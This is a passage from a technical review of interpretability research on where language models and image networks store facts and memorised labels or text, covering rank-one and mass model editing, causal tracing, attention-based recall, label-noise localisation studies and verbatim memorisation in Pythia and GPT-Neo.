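After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine, but it still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before. Edits generalised best when made at the subject's last token and around layer 18, close to the largest effects measured by tracing. Fifteen volunteers compared texts generated after rank-one edits and after limited fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to judge the rank-one text more consistent with the new fact, though they found it slightly less fluent.

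However, rewording a prompt is a fairly easy test. Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to give Rome as the capital of Canada, but the model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". They also made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Over whole datasets, the edits changed the original answer in more than 96% of cases but did much worse on reversed statements and synonyms. They concluded that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge.

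Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged that each edit works in only one direction, so a reversed statement needs a second edit. The failure with synonyms is more damaging, because the unedited model gave the same answer for "toothache" and "tooth pain". But Nishida and colleagues found that unedited models can also fail when a name is changed. If a fact counts as knowledge only when the model can recall it under every name, many facts learned in training would not count either.

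### Where tracing points and where edits work

In GPT-2 XL, tracing and editing agreed when the results were averaged over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues checked whether this agreement holds for individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one at nine of the model's 28 layers. Tracing located many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for editing, yet edits inside that range still worked.

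At layer 6, the default for rank-one editing in this model, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Some of this may be a ceiling effect. Edits achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement at every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same result when they measured success on reworded prompts and on similar subjects. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject, as in causal tracing. Across all these tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

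Hase and colleagues suggest that causal tracing shows where information about a fact passes through the model, which is a different question from where changing the weights can best override that fact. Tracing also drew attention to the subject's last token, where edits do work better on average than at other positions. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well, which would explain why edits succeed at many layers, but not why they also succeed far outside the middle.

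The result undermines the claim that a successful edit shows where a fact is stored. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a new association written into one layer can outweigh an old one that remains intact in another.

### From one edit to thousands

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) extended the method to many facts at once under the name MEMIT. According to *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023), it can insert up to 10,000 associations. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that the two methods pursue the same aim, but that MEMIT no longer requires each new key to return exactly the right value. Instead it minimises the errors on old and new pairs together:

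λ‖ŴK − WK‖² + ‖ŴK\* − V\*‖²

K\* and V\* now contain all the new keys and values, and λ sets the weight of the old ones. The solution is

Ŵ = W + (V\* − WK\*) K\*ᵀ (λC + K\*K\*ᵀ)⁻¹

In the small case above, with λ = 1, this moves the output for France from (1, 0) to about (0.44, 0.56), just over halfway to "Rome". A smaller λ would bring it closer but do more damage to the stored pairs. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers.

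Repeated edits interfere with one another and with other facts, as one would expect if many facts share the same weights. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used ROME and MEMIT to apply edits to GPT-J one after another, drawing on a random set of 2,000 CounterFact examples. With both methods, the model's answers about similar subjects became steadily worse as the edits accumulated. ROME lost almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT, and a single ROME edit was more likely to destabilise the model, but more of MEMIT's edits failed in the first place.

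### How "The capital of France is" leads to "Paris"

Tracing and editing leave open how the model gets from a stored association to an answer. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked this out using about 1,200 CounterFact prompts for each of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, all of which the model answered correctly. Applied to "The capital of France is", their account has three steps:

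1. At "France", the early MLP layers add many things associated with the country to the residual stream.
2. At "is", where the model will answer, attention brings in the relation from "capital of".
3. In higher layers, attention at "is" reads the enriched vector at "France" and extracts "Paris".

For the first step, the researchers converted the residual stream at the subject's last token into a score for each word in the vocabulary. By the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 top-scoring words appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For the American footballer Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". When they removed the MLP outputs from ten consecutive early layers of GPT-2 XL, this share fell by about 88%. Removing the attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

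For the other two steps, they prevented the last position from attending to particular tokens. Blocking the tokens outside the subject, which express the relation, reduced the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking the subject tokens reduced it by up to 60%, and this effect occurred in higher layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject, regardless of their order in the sentence.

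The extraction happens mostly in attention layers. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer added to the last position a vector whose top-scoring word was the final answer in 68.2% of the prompts. At least one MLP layer did so in 31.3%. At the time of extraction, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so attention does more than copy the top-ranked word. In 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) themselves linked the subject to the answer.

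This last finding conflicts with the view that MLP layers store the facts and attention only moves them. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) likewise concludes that recall is the sum of several distinct mechanisms. The evidence is limited because reading a middle layer with the output vocabulary is only an approximation, especially in the early layers, and because information may have moved between positions below the layers where the researchers blocked it.

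In these language models, the MLP layers that matter most for facts are early or in the middle, whereas memorisation in image networks appeared in the last layers. The effect of these MLP layers is greatest at the subject of the sentence. A study of manifold geometry in factual recall therefore has to choose a position in the sentence as well as a layer, since the clouds of activations at "France" and "is" reflect different steps.

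### Looking for individual facts in neurons

If early MLP layers look up facts about a subject, we should be able to find those facts by reverse-engineering one of the layers. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried this on Pythia 2.8B with prompts of the form "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", covering 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football.

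A name such as Michael Jordan takes more than one token, and neither part alone identifies the person. The researchers found that early attention layers combine the parts at the last token of the name, and that the MLP layers then convert the result into a vector representing the athlete. A linear projection of this vector gives the sport. The researchers reduced the lookup to a stack of five MLP layers from the trained model, and this stack named the correct sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

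They then tried to work out how the five layers do this, and by their own account mostly failed. No single neuron or layer held an athlete's sport. The layers gradually improved the representation, and disrupting the connections between them broke the lookup, so the layers were not simply repeating the same computation.

Nanda and colleagues think there may be little more to find inside the early MLP layers. A rule can be broken down into meaningful intermediate steps because it applies to many cases. The link between an athlete's name and a sport is largely arbitrary, so a network can store it in whatever combination of weights gives the right output. Superposition would make the individual entries even harder to separate. They recommend treating the early MLP layers as a lookup table and studying the vectors it produces instead of its internal workings. The study covers only three sports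 in one model, but the failure is informative because the fact was simple and the researchers had already isolated the layers that recall it.

This is also a reason to use geometric measurements, which describe how a layer changes a whole set of activations without identifying each neuron's role.

### Work since 2024

Later research supports parts of each side's position. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the hidden units of MLP layers with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations into features that are easier to interpret. The finding in its title supports the 2020 claim that hidden units respond to recognisable patterns, but not the idea that four or five of them hold a fact.

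The importance of MLP layers also depends on the model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLP layers play a key role in GPT-type models, but found that factual recall in models based on Qwen, a more recent family, depended more on attention than on MLP layers. The results for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J may therefore not hold for current models. The finding also strengthens the objection that the early studies neglected attention.

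Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, accept that MLP layers are crucial for recall but consider the storage mechanism "still unclear". They construct MLPs that store a chosen set of facts, so they know the mechanism from the start, instead of analysing trained models. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) continues this approach, which lets researchers calculate how many facts a layer can hold and test whether a constructed MLP can replace a trained one.

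## Tests of the late-layer account in transformers, 2023 to 2025

From 2023, researchers directly tested the 2021 claim about random labels, which the research on facts had not done. They changed some of the training labels, trained a network to memorise the changed labels, and looked for the layers it needed to reproduce them. They found memorisation spread over many layers in image networks and fine-tuned language models, but close to the output in small transformers trained on arithmetic.

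### Mislabelled images

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in three image datasets to wrong classes. They trained two ResNets and a small vision transformer on each dataset for 50 epochs.

In every layer, the 10% of images with wrong labels contributed about as much to the gradient as the other 90%, so no layer stood out as the place where the network learned the wrong labels. The two contributions also pointed in nearly opposite directions. A ResNet-9 learned most of the wrong labels on CIFAR-10 between epochs 10 and 30, and for most of that time the cosine similarity between the two gradients was below −0.75 in all layers.

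They then rewound single layers, as Stephenson and colleagues had done, and measured accuracy on the mislabelled training images. Rewinding the final layers to their weights from before the network had memorised these images made little difference. The layers that did matter varied with the network and the dataset. In ResNet-50, the third group of layers mattered most on CIFAR-10 and the fourth on MNIST. Much the same layers mattered for correctly labelled images.

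A layer reset to its initial weights may fail only because it no longer fits the layers around it. Maini and colleagues therefore reset one layer, froze the others, and retrained the reset layer on correctly labelled images alone. For most layers of ResNet-9, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, so the other layers must already have held the necessary information. If the wrong labels do not return, the result is harder to interpret, because retraining may have found a different solution. When they retrained the fifth layer on MNIST, accuracy on the mislabelled images rose above 70% and then fell below 10%.

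They next looked for individual units, treating each convolutional channel as one unit. For each image, they switched off the units that mattered most to its prediction until the predicted class changed, while trying to preserve the predictions for other images. In a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, this took 5.1 units on average for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The units lay in several layers, with a similar distribution for both kinds of image.

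This does not prove that five units store a label. A mislabelled picture of a cat still has cat features, which count against its memorised label, so a small disturbance may change the prediction.

Maini and colleagues also showed that training can force memorisation into chosen units. In their method, example-tied dropout, some units in each layer are always active, and each training image has a few extra units that are active only when the network trains on that image. Switching off all the extra units after training on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy on mislabelled images from 99.3% to 3.1% and raised accuracy on new images from 79.3% to 82.7%. It also lowered accuracy on correctly labelled training images from 99.9% to 90.8%, but most of the images the network then got wrong were ambiguous, unusual or wrongly labelled in the original dataset. The experiment shows that memorisation and general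 features can be separated, but not that ordinary training separates them.

Memorisation also builds up gradually in image networks trained without labels. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, took two altered versions of a training image and measured how far apart each layer placed them. They compared this distance, d, between a network trained with the image and one trained without it:

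score = (d_without − d_with) / (d_without + d_with)

A score of 0 means that training on the image made no difference. In a ResNet-9, the average score rose steadily from 0.09 to 0.31, by about 0.03 at each convolutional layer.

Wang and colleagues also compared the attention and MLP layers of a small vision transformer. In the second block, the attention layer raised the memorisation score by 0.008 and the MLP layer by 0.011. In the twelfth and last block, the attention layer raised it by 0.010 and the MLP layer by 0.022. The MLP layer added more memorisation than the attention layer in both blocks, and the gap was larger in the last one.

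### Replacing layers in language models

The closest counterpart of the 2021 study in transformers is the work of Dankers and Titov, who fine-tuned four pretrained language models with 12 layers each (BERT, OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and GPT-Neo-125M) on 12 text classification tasks. Five tasks, including RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, test language understanding. The others cover sentiment, hate speech and topics. They treat each transformer block as one layer, so the results do not separate the role of the MLP from that of attention.

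For each task, they changed 15% of the training labels, always to a different label, and trained for 50 epochs. They also trained a twin of each model on the original labels, with the same random seed. They then used four methods to find the layers responsible for memorisation:

- Layer swapping replaces some of the model's layers with the same layers of its twin.
- Layer retraining resets some layers to their pretrained weights and trains them for five epochs on correctly labelled examples, with the other layers frozen.
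- The gradient method measures how much each layer would have to change for the model to forget the changed labels.
- Probing trains a small classifier to tell relabelled examples from ordinary ones using one layer's activations. A layer counts as important if the classifier does better there than at the layer below.

The first two methods measure memorisation error, the share of relabelled examples for which the model no longer predicts the changed label. Dankers and Titov scaled it so that replacing all 12 layers gives an error of 100%.

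To check the methods, the researchers built models in which they knew which layers had memorised the changed labels. They trained all the layers on RTE but let a second task, with some labels changed, alter only the first two layers, two in the middle, or the last two. Swapping and retraining almost always identified one of the altered layers as the most important. The gradient method and probing did so just over 60% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. The check favours swapping and retraining because these methods also treat layers as separate parts, but the earlier studies had no such check.

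Replacing any one layer usually produced a memorisation error below 15%. For RTE and the film-review task SST-2, two tasks examined closely in OPT-125M, completely undoing memorisation required replacing 7 to 10 adjacent layers. The combined models still worked, with an average error of 0.3% on correctly labelled examples.

Early layers mattered more than late ones overall, especially for the language understanding tasks. When ranked by how much they relied on early versus later layers, the tasks fell in largely the same order across the four models. Probing gave deeper layers more importance than swapping and retraining did, but it was one of the less reliable methods in the check.

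The emphasis on the earliest layers may not extend to larger models. In OPT-1.3B, which has 24 layers, swapping the middle layers undid the most memorisation, and swapping the lowest layers had much less effect. Memorisation was again gradual, and the order of the tasks was similar.

### Following relabelled examples through the layers

To see what happens to the relabelled examples, Dankers and Titov introduced a centroid analysis. It follows examples that truly belong to class b but have the training label a:

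1. At one layer, average the activation vectors of each class to find the two centroids, c_a and c_b.
2. Draw a line through the centroids and project every example of the two classes onto it.
3. Measure each example's distance from c_a along the line and divide it by the distance between the centroids.
4. Repeat for every layer and every pair of classes.

For an example x with activation vector h(x), the position on the line is

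position(x) = (h(x) − c_a)·(c_b − c_a) / ‖c_b − c_a‖²

An example level with the centroid of its true class has position 1, and one level with the centroid of its new class has position 0. Suppose the new class has its centroid c_a at (0, 0) and the true class has its centroid c_b at (4, 0). A relabelled example at (3, 2) has position 0.75 and is still closer to its true class. If a later layer moves it to (1, 2) and the centroids stay fixed, its position falls to 0.25 and it is closer to its new class. The crossing point is the first layer at which the average relabelled example is closer to the new class.

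In nearly all the models and tasks, the relabelled examples moved gradually from one centroid to the other, beginning in the first layers. In OPT-125M, replacing the bottom six layers with its twin's prevented the crossing on every task. Replacing the top six prevented it on only a few, because on many tasks the examples had already crossed before those layers. For instance, replacing the top six was less effective on RTE than on TREC, a topic task.

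The models usually generalised poorly on tasks with an early crossing. Dankers and Titov measured generalisation by repeatedly training on a random half of the data and testing on the other half. A task's score is the share of examples whose correct label the model predicts with above-chance probability when they are held out of training. The rank correlation between this score and the depth of the crossing point was 0.75 across all tasks and models, and ranged from 0.72 to 0.94 within single models.

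The late-layer account is partly right for these models. The better a model generalises on a task, the more layers it takes to stop processing a relabelled example according to its true class. However, the correlation between generalisation and the depth of memorisation falls to 0.56 when layer replacement and the other localisation methods determine that depth. The crossing point is where relabelled examples move from their true class to their assigned one, but the weights responsible for memorisation may be in other layers.

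The analysis also leaves out most of the geometry in the 2021 account, because it tracks only a group's average position along one line and ignores how far the group spreads in other directions. Relabelled examples could cross to their new class while their point cloud shrinks, grows or keeps its shape, so these results neither confirm nor refute the claim that memorisation reduces manifold radius and dimension.

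### Why the studies disagree

The main differences in design are as follows.

| | Stephenson and colleagues | Maini and colleagues | Dankers and Titov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | Convolutional | Two ResNets and a vision transformer | Transformer language models |
| Training | From scratch, up to 1,000 epochs | From scratch, 50 epochs | Fine-tuning, 50 epochs |
| Changed labels | 50% in the main experiments | 10% in the main experiments | 15% |
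| Can the new label be the true one? | Yes | No | No |
| Classes | 100 | 10 | 2 to 8 |
| Main evidence | Manifold geometry, rewinding single layers | Gradients, rewinding and retraining single layers, removing units | Replacing 1 to 12 layers, gradients, probing |

With so many differences, the studies cannot show which one matters most, but some are more plausible causes than others.

The choice of measurement may explain part of the disagreement, since a gradual process could look abrupt when measured by manifold capacity. Capacity stays near its floor until examples with the same random label form reasonably compact clouds. If each layer moved the relabelled examples slightly towards their new classes, capacity might barely change at first and then rise quickly near the output, while the centroid analysis would detect the movement from the beginning.

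Layer replacement tends to make early layers look important because replacing an early layer changes the input to every layer above it, whereas replacing a late one leaves the changes made by earlier layers in the residual stream. Dankers and Titov explain their own results similarly, arguing that an intervention works best before the relabelled examples have moved far from their true class.

The rewinding experiments also measured different outcomes. Stephenson and colleagues mainly found that rewinding a late layer restored accuracy on new images, while Maini and colleagues tested whether the network still gave the mislabelled training images their wrong labels. A late layer could cause most of the loss of accuracy on new images even if much of the information about individual images is stored in other layers.

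The amount to memorise also differed greatly. The image networks had to fit random labels for 25,000 images, half of the CIFAR-100 training set, while learning visual features from scratch. The language models started from weights that already represented text well, and had to memorise only about 375 to 2,400 changed labels among 2,500 to 16,000 training examples. Small adjustments in many layers may have been enough.

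Residual connections could also help spread memorisation, because they add up small contributions from many layers. The networks of Maini and colleagues all had them, while VGG-16 and AlexNet do not. But the ResNet-18 in the 2021 study had them too, and rewinding still had its effect in the last two layers, so residual connections cannot be the whole explanation.

Fine-tuning does not always have its main effect in early layers. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares versions of GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on clean data with versions fine-tuned on data where 20% to 40% of the labels or answers were wrong. In most cases, the two versions of a model represented test texts in nearly the same way in early layers and differed more in later layers. This is weaker evidence about memorisation because the comparison used new texts, not the mislabelled training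 examples. Differences can also accumulate in the residual stream, so the layers where they are largest need not be the ones that caused them.

### Opposite labels in two-class tasks

When Dankers and Titov assign new labels, they never reuse the original one. Seven of their 12 tasks have only two classes, so a changed label in those tasks is always the opposite of the true one. Stephenson and colleagues had warned against excluding the true label, because the remaining labels then carry information about what the example is. The consequences described next are inferred from the two designs, and neither paper states them.

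With two classes, a model can fit a changed label by working out the true class as usual, recognising the example as an exception, and reversing the answer. It has to memorise which examples are exceptions, but not their labels. With 100 classes and labels drawn at random, knowing the true class does not help the model determine the changed label.

The 2021 comparison between permuted and restored examples would also fail on such data. If the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative, every relabelled review now called positive is truly negative, and vice versa. Grouping these reviews by their new labels or by their true labels therefore gives the same two groups with the names swapped. Their radius, dimension and capacity would be identical at every layer, whatever the model had memorised. A test of the manifold account in language models needs more than two classes or a different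 comparison.

The number of classes does not appear to explain why some tasks rely on earlier layers than others. Most of the tasks with late crossings had more than two classes, so Dankers and Titov reduced those tasks to their two most common classes and trained the models again. On average, the crossing came 0.85 layers earlier, and the order of the tasks stayed much the same. Having only two opposite labels may bring memorisation forward slightly, but this check used only one random seed.

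### Wrong answers in arithmetic and reasoning

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks with clear rules. One was adding two four-digit numbers, with 40,000 training examples. The other was answering questions about invented people, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which require combining two facts. In the main experiments, 5% of the training answers were wrong. In the addition task, every digit of a wrong answer differed from the corresponding digit of the correct answer, so correct addition could not produce any part of it.

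The models learned the rule before they memorised the wrong answers. By step 4,000 of training, the addition model gave the correct first digit for nearly all the sums that had wrong answers in the training data. It began to memorise those wrong answers after about step 5,000. By the end of training, it reproduced them and still added new numbers almost perfectly.

Du and colleagues then converted the residual stream at each layer into a predicted digit, using the model's own output weights. At the second-to-last layer of the four-layer model, this gave the correct digit for about half of the sums with memorised wrong answers, and the memorised digit for about 10%. At the final layer, it gave the correct digit for close to 0% of these sums and the memorised digit for close to 100%. A model with the Qwen2.5-0.5B architecture, also trained from scratch, showed the same pattern, with correct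 answers in earlier layers and memorised ones in later layers.

This is much closer to the 2021 account than the results from fine-tuned models are, so the transformer architecture alone probably doesn't lead to early memorisation. It also fits the correlation that Dankers and Titov found, since these models generalised very well. But reading a middle layer this way is only approximate, so memorisation may begin earlier than the predicted digits suggest.

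The models also seem to use the correct calculation when they recall a wrong answer. To answer the question about Adam by applying the rule, a model must first identify his mentor, whereas it could recall a memorised answer by linking the whole question directly to that answer. Du and colleagues removed the residual-stream directions that identified the mentor. This made both correct and memorised answers less probable, although the effect on memorised answers was smaller.

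For addition, they traced part of the memorisation to hidden units in the MLP layers. One unit responded to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The model had memorised 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, instead of the correct 7564. The unit's activation for this sum fell from 2.07 before memorisation to 0.18 afterwards, while its general pattern of responses stayed largely the same.

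To test whether such changes cause memorisation, Du and colleagues replaced the final model's MLP activations, one layer at a time, with those from before memorisation. Doing this in the higher layers sharply reduced the model's ability to reproduce wrong answers but had little effect on new sums. This is good evidence that the higher MLP layers help to produce memorised labels. The models were small and the tasks artificial, so large language models may not memorise in the same way.

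Whether a network learns the rule or the exceptions first may depend on the training method. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained plain networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 113, using the whole training set at every step. At the start of training, these networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones, as did a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits. Liu and Lu suggest that a wrong label can produce a larger gradient than a correct one, which agrees with the gradients Maini and colleagues measured.

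Even with 80% of the labels wrong, the networks learned the rule for modular addition, although this was mostly not visible in their outputs. The weights of a network that has learned modular addition rise and fall periodically as the input number increases. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each hidden unit, the networks answered new problems almost perfectly. The removed frequencies could still reproduce many of the wrong labels. Dividing whole units into a generalising group and a memorising group also improved accuracy on new problems, but by less. In these networks, a single unit's weights can contain parts of both the rule and the memorised wrong labels.

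## Where language models hold text they repeat word for word

Researchers study memorised text by picking out passages that a model can reproduce and looking for the weights on which the reproduction depends. They cannot compare clouds under true and random labels, as they do for images, because running text has no class labels. Much of this work on text uses GPT-Neo and Pythia, two model families trained on the Pile, a public text collection.

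### Extraction tests

Studies of Pythia usually run the extraction test with a 32-token prompt and a 32-token continuation, and call a sequence 32-extractable if it passes. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) also uses prompts of 16 and 50 tokens, each with a continuation of the same length.

A sequence fails the test if even one token is wrong. When Eichin and colleagues reran the test on sequences that an earlier study had listed as 32-extractable from the same Pythia models, 10% to 20% failed. Only a small fraction of the tokens differed, probably because of tiny numerical differences in hardware and software. Still, exact matches form a fairly distinct group. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) scored sequences by the share of continuation tokens that matched. Most scores were low, but there was a sharp peak at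 a complete match.

### An attention head in a small model

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, studied GPT-Neo 125M, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. They gave the model the first half of 13,450 paragraphs, each 100 tokens long, and it reproduced the second half exactly for 442 of them. For comparison, they used 12,422 paragraphs where it reproduced at most the first ten tokens of the second half.

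The gradient of the loss on a paragraph measures how strongly that loss depends on each weight. Gradients were smaller overall for memorised paragraphs, which the model already predicts well, but a larger share of the gradient lay in the lower layers, for both attention and MLP layers. Attention head 2 in layer 1 (counting from zero) stood out. It attends mainly to rare words, and its attention to a token had a correlation of −0.97 with how common the token was.

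Stoehr and colleagues checked whether the gradients had identified weights that matter by training only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. They trained these for ten steps to make memorised text less likely without changing how the model continued other text. This erased more of the memorised text than training all the weights, and it did less damage to the model's other continuations. Training a random 0.1% of the weights did not work.

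Rare words in the prompt also mattered. In a newsletter notice, replacing the word "email" shortened the exact match from 50 tokens to 5, even though the word came about 20 tokens before the continuation. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may combine a paragraph's rare words into a signature and use it to look up the rest of the paragraph.

### Planted memories

Nobody knows in advance which weights a localisation method should find for naturally memorised text. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, therefore trained models to memorise sentences using weights they had chosen. The 156 sentences defined things that became widely known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they chose a random 0.1% or 1% of the hidden units in the MLP layers and fine-tuned only the output weights of those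 units until the model had memorised the sentence. They then counted how many of the chosen units each localisation method found.

In a second test, they used sequences that the models had memorised in ordinary training, 505 for each Pythia model. For one sequence at a time, they switched off the hidden units that a method ranked highest and measured how many of the sequence's tokens the model still predicted correctly. They also measured this for the other memorised sequences, which should have been unaffected. The table gives the results for Pythia-6.9B when each method selected 0.5% of the units in a layer.

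| Method | Planted units found (0.1% planted) | Accuracy lost on the target sequence | Accuracy lost on other memorised sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 82.3% | 57.7 points | 14.7 points |
| Slimming | 71.0% | 48.7 points | 11.3 points |
| Activations | 59.5% | 26.8 points | 8.1 points |
| Integrated gradients | 39.6% | 32.3 points | 4.9 points |
| Random choice | 0.5% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |

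The two best methods come from network pruning. They learn a mask over all the units at once that keeps the loss on the sequence low with as few units as possible. The other methods score each unit separately, either by the size of its contribution to the layer's output or by integrated gradients, which Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons. The pruning methods probably did better because scoring units separately misses how they interact.

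All the methods did far better than chance, but none found units that served only one sequence. In GPT-2 XL, switching off the units for one postal address also damaged the model's memory of other addresses. The memories were also spread over many layers. Removing a fixed number of units from a single layer erased much less of the target than removing the same number across all layers. The bottom layer was an exception, but removing units there also damaged other memorised text.

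Chang and colleagues planted and searched for memorised text only in MLP layers, because earlier work had treated those layers as the model's memory. Their results show that MLP units contribute to recitation, but cannot show whether attention contributes as much.

### How one training step changes the loss on a passage

Eichin and colleagues tracked memorisation through training, using checkpoints of six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their method calculates how much each part of a training step improves or worsens the model's prediction of a given passage.

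Suppose a step moves the weights from θ to θ′. The loss ℓ on passage x changes by

ℓ(θ′; x) − ℓ(θ; x) = Φ(x)·(θ′ − θ)

where Φ(x) is the gradient of that loss, averaged along the straight line from θ to θ′. The equation is exact, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change in height. The step itself is a sum of parts, one for each training sequence in the batch, one for momentum (the influence of earlier gradients) and one for weight decay. If u is the amount that one part subtracts from the weights, its effect on the loss is

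−Φ(x)·u = −‖Φ(x)‖ × ‖u‖ × cos(Φ(x), u)

The three factors have separate meanings:

- Sensitivity, ‖Φ(x)‖, is how sharply the loss on the passage reacts when the weights move.
- Update size, ‖u‖, is how far this part of the step moves the weights.
- Alignment, the cosine, is how well the movement matches the direction that improves the prediction of the passage.

With a sensitivity of 2, an update size of 0.1 and an alignment of 0.3, the loss falls by 0.06. If the alignment is −0.3 instead, the loss rises by 0.06 and the model partly forgets the passage. The product Φ(x)·u is a sum over individual weights, so it can also be split by layer or layer type.

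Eichin and colleagues analysed simulated training steps rather than Pythia's actual ones. At each checkpoint, they inserted the passages they were studying into a batch from the end of the training data and simulated one step. The published checkpoints lack the state of the optimiser, which rescales each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so they estimated this scale from 256 other sequences and left out momentum. They calculated that sampling error in the estimate changes the update by about 4%, or by less than 10% if the gradients have many extreme values. These figures exclude any error from leaving out momentum.

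### Four groups of passages

For each model, Eichin and colleagues chose four groups of 32 sequences, leaving out code and text with repeating patterns. The table shows the typical alignments in Pythia-1B. Self-alignment is the alignment between a passage and the update it produces when it appears in the batch.

| Group | 32-extractable | Copies in training data | Self-alignment | Alignment with updates from other text |
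|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recited | Yes | More than 5 | 0.3 to 0.4 | Increasingly negative from step 256 |
| Recollected | Yes | Up to 5 | About 0.25 | Near zero |
| Duplicated control | No | More than 5 | About 0.18 | Near zero |
| Control | No | Up to 5 | About 0.18 | Near zero |

Under plain gradient descent with small steps, self-alignment would be close to 1 for every passage, because the update would follow the passage's own gradient. The optimiser's rescaling turns the update away from that direction. Differences in self-alignment therefore mostly reflect how the distribution of a passage's gradient over the weights compares with that of other text.

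The last column helps explain why recited passages need many copies. Weight decay and updates from other text keep undoing what the model has learned about these passages, so it has to see them again. This affects recollected passages much less. The forgetting was concentrated in layers 0 to 3 and was weaker in larger models, which may be one reason larger models memorise more.

The loss on recited passages fell below the loss on controls by step 256, and the loss on recollected passages did so by step 1,000, both within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model's top prediction was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in memorised continuations, almost twice the rate for the controls.

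These early differences cannot all come from memorisation. By step 1,000, the model has trained on only about 1% of its data, so a passage with five or fewer copies has had at most about a 5% chance of appearing. Most recollected passages must have been easier to predict for some other reason, such as common phrasing or near-copies elsewhere in the data.

Eichin and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to predict which of the 128 sequences the finished model would reproduce. At step 10,000 of Pythia-1B's training, the classifier was right for 90.6% of the sequences when it used both the current loss and the measures above, and for 84.4% when it used the loss alone, a difference of eight sequences. For Pythia-6.9B, the figures were 88.3% and 77.3%. Half of the test sequences were memorised, which makes the task much easier than screening a real dataset. If only one sequence in a hundred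 were memorised and the classifier had the same error rate on memorised and unmemorised sequences, about nine in ten of the sequences it flagged would not be memorised.

### Learning in MLP layers, recall through attention

The learning signal was strongest in the lower part of the network, where sensitivity and self-alignment were both highest. MLP layers contributed more than any other type of layer to the self-alignment of memorised passages, and about twice as much as they did for the controls. For recollected passages, the input embeddings (the initial token vectors) contributed about as much as the MLP layers.

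The weights that mattered most for recall were mainly elsewhere. Eichin and colleagues scored each weight by adding up its contributions to lowering the loss on the 64 memorised passages, up to a given checkpoint. They then set the highest-scoring weights of the finished model to zero. They left out the embeddings because zeroing weights there damaged ordinary prediction as much as recitation.

In Pythia-1B, scores from the first 2,000 steps were enough to find a small set of weights, 0.02% of those eligible, whose removal stopped nearly all exact recitation. With scores from later checkpoints, removing 0.002% was enough. (The paper's main text labels the values 0.0002 and 0.00002 as percentages, but its appendix makes clear that they are fractions.) The model has about 800 million weights outside its embeddings, so the two sets contain roughly 160,000 and 16,000 weights. The smaller removals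 raised the loss on control text by less than 0.1.

Most of these weights were in attention layers. In models of up to one billion parameters, removing a single head, head 0 in layer 0, had almost the same effect, leaving only five of the 32 recited passages and one of the 32 recollected ones extractable. However, it also raised the loss on control text by about 0.25, a 28% increase in perplexity (the exponential of the loss), so ordinary prediction evidently depends on this head too.

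A model can store a passage in one place and still depend on another place to recall it. An MLP layer relies on attention for information about the earlier words. If an attention head in a low layer stops supplying that information, the MLP layers above it receive an unfamiliar input and may fail to produce the passage, even though their weights have not changed. Removing one head disabled dozens of unrelated passages at once, which suggests that the head supplied an input they all need, rather than storing the wording of all of them by itself. Stoehr and colleagues proposed a signature of rare words, which would be an input of this kind.

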